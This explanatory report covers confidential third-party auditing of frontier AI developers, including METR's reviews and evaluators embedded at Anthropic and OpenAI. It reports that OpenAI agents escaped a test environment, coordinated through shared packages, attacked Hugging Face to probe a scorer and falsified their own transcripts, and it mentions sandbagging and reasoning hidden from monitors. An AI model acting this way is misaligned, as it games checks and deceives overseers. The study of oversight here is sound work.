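# Confidential neutral intermediaries as a model for third-party oversight of AI developers

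## What a confidential neutral intermediary is, and why AI auditing raises the question

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Outsiders can use these developers' products and read what the companies choose to publish, but they cannot see the models kept for internal use, the incidents handled internally or the details of how the systems were trained. A regulator considering a new rule or a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI product therefore relies largely on the developer's own account of how safe the systems are.

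Full publication would create its own problems, because a description of a model's safeguards also helps people trying to get round them, and rivals would want to read about training methods. Evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, hold hazardous material too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks them to explain what they measured and how, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a result means what it seems to mean. According to a summary by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, it also allows for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, and techniques for breaking safeguards, to prevent misuse and to keep test material from contaminating later results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*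 (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings, who said that what developers count as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, leading to arguments and redactions.

Other fields have handled this difficulty with a confidential neutral intermediary, an outside body that takes no side, has private access to an institution, and limits what it tells anyone else. The Red Cross visits prisons on roughly these terms. Ombuds offices hear complaints inside workplaces, NASA collects confidential reports from aviation, and examiners work inside banks. Anthropic has compared the evaluators it admitted in 2026 to bank examiners.

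### Confidentiality, neutrality, independence and authority

Discussions of outside oversight often treat confidentiality, neutrality, independence and authority as one property. Confidentiality determines who hears what the intermediary has learned. Neutrality means taking no side, whether between an institution and the people it affects or between political camps. Independence depends on who pays the intermediary and who appoints it. Authority is the power to compel entry, documents, testimony or a change of practice.

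An organisation can have any of these without the rest. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (September 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much money and effort into AI risk. An evaluator could face this complaint about neutrality without ever having taken a developer's money. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) described a request to officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Such a request does not change the centre's legal powers, but it puts the centre's independence in doubt.

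Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, while private evaluators need an invitation. In March 2026 the Commission drafted detailed rules for such proceedings, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, examined. Experts told Reuters that they worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would make an evaluator's income less dependent on the company it examines, though who appoints the evaluator is a separate question. The EU was still deciding how to assess independence in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the requirements that external evaluators should meet.

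### Five questions to put to every case

Labels such as "independent" or "confidential" hide a good deal of variation, so it helps to ask the same concrete questions of each arrangement.

1. What may the intermediary see? Access runs from a few interviews up to the position of an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.
2. Who receives its findings? The audience may be the managers responsible, the board, a regulator, the people affected or the general public.
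3. Who can block or cut the findings? A publication veto lets the inspected party stop a report from appearing at all, while a redaction right lets it remove particular information first. A silent exit is less conspicuous. The inspected party can leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part, and outsiders then cannot distinguish an abandoned assessment from one that never began.
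4. When may the intermediary break its silence? An escalation rule, fixed in advance, sets out when it may go public or tell an authority. Courts can also force the matter, unless the intermediary has privilege, a legal protection against having to testify or hand over confidential records.
5. Which backstop stands behind it? A backstop is a separate body with power to compel or punish, which acts when private persuasion fails.

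### Candour against pressure

There are two competing hypotheses about what confidentiality does. The candour hypothesis holds that it makes institutions more open. Managers who expect publication hand over as little as they can, and employees who expect punishment keep quiet about mistakes. A credible promise of discretion makes both more willing to talk, so the intermediary learns more and earlier, and can press for a repair before anyone's reputation is at stake.

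There are signs of the underlying problem in AI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on three workshops of developers, evaluators and security specialists, describes developers restricting access out of security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need. Google supported the project. Reuters reported a related fear at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. These concerns are reasons to protect technical secrets, but they give little reason to keep an embarrassing finding private. A narrow right to redact would address them about as well as a veto over publication.

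According to the pressure hypothesis, confidentiality removes a developer's reason to fix faults. Customers cannot switch supplier over a fault they have never heard of, and legislators and courts cannot respond to it either. Management weighs the cost of a repair only against the displeasure of an intermediary that has promised confidentiality and wants to be invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, seems to have had a similar concern in September 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), its conditions for working inside developers included freedom to publish and immunity from retaliation. Advocacy groups made a similar objection to government secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release the voluntary framework under which federal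 agencies review the most capable models.

Both hypotheses could be right. Confidentiality might increase what an intermediary learns and also reduce the share of those problems that anyone fixes. Strong evidence for the first effect would be an institution that refused further access after an intermediary published. Strong evidence for the second would be a fault that managers ignored for years in private and fixed within weeks of exposure. Problems that institutions fix quietly leave no public trace, while those left unfixed under confidentiality come out in scandals and inquiries. Counting the known cases will therefore make confidentiality look worse than it is, and taking institutions at their word about quiet successes will make it look better.

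### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, sets out a detailed plan for giving outsiders private access to AI developers. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that already evaluate models for developers. They therefore have direct experience of the work, and some of them would benefit if there were more of it.

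An audit is a check of an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard, by someone independent of it. In the version Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors verify what a developer claims about safety and security, for example that it ran a certain test before release, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". This excludes most current outside testing, because most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have.

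Brundage and colleagues favour more publication by developers but argue that it cannot close the gap alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They expect the problem to grow. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where the public cannot test them. Criminals and hostile states already misuse AI, which gives companies grounds to publish less about safeguards. Systems made of many interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output, and a capable model may deliberately underperform on a test.

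The argument is persuasive for hazardous details and model internals, but much less so for the terms on which evaluators work. The same authors report that developers usually engage evaluators under custom, confidential contracts, can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and sometimes do not name the evaluator at all. Publishing a contract's rules on access and redaction would hardly help an attacker, and the authors call for transparent, standard terms.

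Readers who cannot see the evidence need another way to judge how reliable a conclusion is. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level specifies how much the auditor checked directly and how much it took on trust. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor works from | What a reader may conclude | What remains possible |
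|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, company statements | Standard tests and a review of documents turned up no glaring problem in one system | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, safety documents, incident records, staff interviews | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | Problems in unsampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
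| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run would have come to light | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

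The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's safety. An auditor could in principle conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A clean result at AAL-1 means that a small team looked for a few weeks, mostly believed what the company told it, and found nothing alarming. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models (those within about a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

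Much of the work of moving from one level to the next is ruling out what the paper calls abstraction errors, findings that are true of the thing examined but misleading about the company. An auditor may establish that the flagship chatbot is well controlled without learning of an internal model with broader permissions. Or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor examined.

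The proposed auditor resembles a confidential neutral intermediary in that it sees private material and passes on only part of it. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary, which the company may write and the auditor attests is fair, and disputes over redaction go to arbitration. The alternative is evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can judge it. Under the summary model, readers have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as financial auditing failures that show the danger of auditors drawing most of their revenue from a few large clients. Their safeguards include a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body that audits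 the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. That body can discipline auditors, but it would still take a regulator or a court to compel a developer to fix what an audit finds.

Researchers disagree about whether private firms should do this work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found government more involved where the information is sensitive, the risks are uncertain, checking is costly and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In US aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses only the auditors. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations of AI models, especially those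 that require access to a model's internals. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and because they want to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. The comparison of nine regimes cannot settle this disagreement, because it recorded who does the auditing but did not measure how well they do it.

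### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators commonly describe access to a model in three grades. With black-box access, they can send it questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word. White-box access gives them everything, including the weights and the ability to retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators also run short of time and information about the model, which this scale leaves out. They note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time can miss a dangerous ability because it had no chance to adapt its tests and run them again.

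More access also creates more security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven, including theft or manipulation of the model, stolen credentials, and access that persists after the work ends. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. They think known safeguards can probably contain these risks. Such safeguards include temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model's internals without obtaining its weights.

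However, more access does not always make an audit better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much audits improve with access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. For each of three tasks, they varied how much access each auditor had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was.

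One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small gain from seeing inside makes sense, because the unfairness in question is a property of the outputs. Another task was to catch a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Accuracy improved only as the auditor saw more of the internals.

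The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access.

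A developer worried about its secrets gives up far less by sharing one layer than by sharing the whole model, so these results leave room for negotiation. The manipulation task matters more for a confidential intermediary, which usually depends on its host's good faith. If the host may be substituting answers, query access alone is nearly worthless, however long the intermediary keeps querying. The evidence is limited because two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the lie detectors' score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

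In practice, developers and evaluators negotiate access, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could pursue seven questions agreed beforehand but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's AI safety law did not even require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law's definition of a critical incident did not cover it.

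## METR's confidential assessments of AI companies, 2023 to May 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and whether their developers could lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023 as it became a separate organisation. Between 2023 and May 2026 it gained much more freedom to publish what it learned inside AI companies, but it still had access only when a company invited it.

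### Money and conflicts of interest

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also declines donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR also earns a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in the reports they affect.

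METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all outside assessors compensation, either in money or in free use of its models. Some assessors decline, and the payment never depends on the results. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Donors could replace that subsidy, but refusing fees does not remove METR's main dependence on the companies, because only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models.

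Former employment creates another kind of conflict. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, sold OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI. The company later said by email that it would release Barnes from that clause, though it was unclear whether the email was legally binding. Barnes did not recall worrying about financial penalties, but thought that signing the agreement had probably had some effect.

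### Publishing with the company's approval

METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which dates from March 2023, gave the public very little assurance. METR later objected when people called it an audit, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations, "not providing meaningful oversight". Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence release decisions. The evaluators also had poor access to GPT-4. OpenAI did not let them fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks), and they could not test the version OpenAI eventually released, which had improvements relevant to the abilities they were looking for.

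METR later began publishing its evaluations routinely. It lists 13 from March 2023 to November 2025, ten of them done in partnership with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, were all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR needs no permission to write about a model that is already public, but it can't learn about unreleased systems or what happens inside a company this way.

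In partnerships, the developer's contract determines what an evaluator may publish. In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with assessors, who must submit their publications for written approval. OpenAI said this was to protect confidential information and check facts. Its definition of confidential information is very broad, covering the terms of the contract itself and anything an assessor creates or discovers by using a model that will still be unreleased on the planned publication date. An assessor's own test results therefore stay confidential until OpenAI releases the model or gives permission. This matters most if OpenAI keeps a dangerous model for internal use, because no release would then lift the restriction. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. The terms give assessors no legal privilege. They may obey a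 court order to disclose, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

The cuts METR has reported under this system were small. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed from its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist it had used with OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable for a document METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

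### Judging what Anthropic removed

In August 2025 METR began a different kind of work with Anthropic. Anthropic wrote its own case that its models posed very little "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted text, questioned the company and published a critique. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was low. It also assessed the passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, using four criteria:

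- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.
- Balance: whether the cuts weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

METR found the cuts small and justified. Most concerned training methods and differences between generations of models, information that competitors could have used. Only a few affected METR's assessment, mainly an estimate of how much Anthropic had increased the computing power used for Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that METR had seen this estimate but kept the figure private. Readers therefore had to rely on METR, which could not directly verify the figure and relied on Anthropic for it.

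METR's private questioning also exposed a mistake by Anthropic. Companies monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This gives the candour hypothesis some support, because Anthropic answered detailed questions and corrected itself. It is weaker evidence that secrecy was necessary, since persistent public questions might have exposed the same mistake.

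METR had less success in checking Anthropic's answers against what its employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it finished.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, applied the same criteria to five redactions in a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted all five on balance, but criticized Anthropic for labelling one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and for redacting part of another that it could have published with little downside. METR did not apply its criteria to facts that Anthropic shared only in private messages, some of which led METR to drop or soften objections. The criteria cover only material that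 a company removes from a report, not facts that it left out from the start.

METR also listed the objections it withdrew after Anthropic revised its text, including two significant issues and six minor ones. Readers can see from this list some of what Anthropic changed in response to private criticism.

Anthropic still had a general veto over publication. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review was published. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about Anthropic's training and published the rest. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

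### A conclusion without adequate evidence

The same veto applied in May 2026, when METR published its most critical review of the series. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who estimated whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

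METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this survey could not support the argument. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a probability of almost a half. Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, but did not message colleagues whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

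METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that basis alone. It accepted the conclusion only because its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field supported it. METR published two versions of its assessment, one of Anthropic's original text and one anticipating corrections, and recommended that readers use the first, which was harsher. Anthropic had received a list of METR's objections on 25 March, before publication on 8 May, and made no redactions.

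Anthropic could have stopped this review and did not, which counts in its favour. But METR endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, even where it criticised the reasoning. The reviews therefore don't show how a company would use its veto if a review found its models dangerous.

### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

METR's next publication, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), removed the veto and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR examined how the companies used AI internally, rather than waiting for each public release. The process had six steps.

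1. METR negotiated an agreement with each company. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, worked on the negotiations and the structure of the pilot.
2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.
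3. METR wrote a separate private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Until it approved any, it could make a silent exit.
5. METR wrote an industry-wide report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It presented the draft as a notice, not a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.
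6. METR published the report in May 2026, at over 300 pages. No company had a right to stop it.

METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it or shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the depth of access for this conclusion, which METR could state without caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR drew on its own tests, public documents, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and its researcher's time testing safeguards inside Anthropic. In October 2026, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

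The table shows how far companies' control over publication had narrowed by then.

| Work | What METR could examine | What the company could block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early models; no fine-tuning and no final version of GPT-4 | Any disclosure of findings |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The unreleased model, including its reasoning; answers about its training | Publication, through OpenAI's review and approval |
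| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one interview | Confidential details; by informal understanding, not METR's conclusions about safety |
| Anthropic's risk reports, March and May 2026 | Unredacted text or private supplements, and answers to questions | Confidential details, or the whole review |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Best internal models and private information from four companies | Its own non-public facts, or its participation, but not the report |

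The companies lost the veto but kept control over the disclosure of their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, it withheld nothing important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

### Why a silent exit misleads readers

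Suppose six companies join a confidential assessment, the evaluator finds serious faults at two of them, and those two leave after reading their private reports. The public report then covers only the four companies without serious faults. Every sentence in it could be true, but a reader would conclude that the problem is absent from the industry when the evaluator had found it at a third of the participating companies.

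Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in 2026. The four companies in METR's report may have been the only ones that started, or others may have dropped out for ordinary reasons such as a lack of staff time. Selective exit was possible because a company could see its private report before it had to approve anything. The right to leave also gave leverage to companies that stayed, since a company that objected to a particular disclosure could threaten to withdraw. METR would then have had to weigh publishing that information against losing the company's participation.

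METR cannot routinely announce that no company withdrew from an assessment, because its silence after a later one would then reveal a withdrawal. The practical alternative is to name the participants at the start, much as Anthropic let METR disclose in March 2026 that a review was under way. A company could still withdraw, but it would have to explain why.

Offering the silent exit made some sense in a pilot because the companies had no legal duty to take part, METR had no established template to show them, and even a company that left would have received findings its managers could act on. It is unknown whether any of the four would have refused without the option, so it may not have improved access, but it certainly reduced the information available to readers.

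### What METR left out to keep good relations

METR was unusually frank that its reliance on strong relationships with companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgements along the way. Its examples were the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions unless it had a fairly strong case. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark each removal.

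METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It did not identify these claims, and it stood by its conclusions. A careful editor might cut such claims from any report, but concern for relations with the companies could lead an evaluator to apply this test more strictly to criticism than to praise. Many small omissions could then make the companies look better even if every sentence in the report were true.

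METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This restraint probably harms the public more than the missing claims do. Customers and regulators can put pressure on a company that is clearly behind its competitors, but an industry-wide finding doesn't show them which company that is. If the pressure hypothesis is right, the worst performer gains most from the restraint. METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

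### Keeping secrets inside METR

Companies share this material only if they trust METR not to leak it. METR described its precautions in February 2026. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the most restricted level, only researchers working directly on an evaluation may know which developer is involved, what the model can do and when testing takes place. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers on the evaluation can see what the model writes, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

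New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn to keep sensitive names out of calendar entries, which may appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and to avoid betting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a denial "reveals information by exclusion". METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. In August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, but METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

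Under one rule, staff must base any comments about the companies on public information alone, and should avoid sweeping judgements outside official communications. A researcher may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a particular component, but should not say that no company has anything close to a certain capability. Without this rule, an offhand remark could reveal a test result. The rule also prevents some of the people who know most about unreleased models from sharing much of that knowledge in public debate. A legislator who asks one of them for an informal opinion will get an answer based on public sources.

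METR's public outline of the policy contains no escalation rule, so it does not cover what a METR researcher should do after learning from confidential material that a company had misled the public about a serious danger and would not correct itself. The full policy includes guidance on difficult cases and may have such a rule.

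## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Between July and November 2026, evaluators began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, for a few days at first and later for months. Both companies agreed that the evaluators would publish their conclusions but kept the right to remove evidence, which Anthropic used heavily in November.

### Six days investigating OpenAI's agents

OpenAI admitted the first group of evaluators after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face together.

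METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry that followed. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, started work in OpenAI's offices on 29 July for what OpenAI had planned as a two-day visit. Their first private report raised questions about how the company had put its datasets together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. Their second report noted gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set. These return visits support the candour hypothesis, because the company gave more once the investigators told it privately what was missing. But OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it also had public reasons to look cooperative.

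The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. This was far too much to read in the time available, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited METR's review to events from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its fixes would work. Management had more reason to be embarrassed by those two questions than by anything within the scope.

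On 26 August METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Transcripts were one of METR's two main sources, so the falsifications limit how far anyone can rely on its other findings.

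OpenAI had already given the public a partial account of the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls starting the investigation a week before that talk. OpenAI then published a technical report in the same week as METR's. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's report mostly repeated the talk, and that the biggest revelation in METR's was the number of agents involved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covered the two together, as a company report and an outside analysis. METR's findings had partly informed OpenAI's report, but METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. Readers could compare the two reports, but no independent party had checked OpenAI's.

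METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI used its right to redact and limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the text in response to OpenAI's comments. It admitted that it worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

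Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed about how much this access was worth. One objected that the investigators could not use the model behind 95% of the activity and had analysed the transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour, so their method would have failed if the models had really been conspiring. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information. The return visits made the records more complete, but without the model behind most of the activity, the investigators still could not change an agent's instructions and see whether it behaved differently, which would have been the most direct way to test an explanation of its motives.

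### Anthropic's terms for METR

An investigation that begins after an incident also cannot prevent it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluation itself. Its point about timing is still sound, because one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI and tests timed to a public release would have missed it.

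In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to the proposal regardless of what its competitors did.

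Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace. According to Akinai (2026), they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto the results, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

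Evaluators would see material that Anthropic considers too hazardous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment, but Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. One client's fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but it may matter a good deal to the team that wants the contract renewed.

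### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor receives only what its own project needs.

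The projects differ considerably. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

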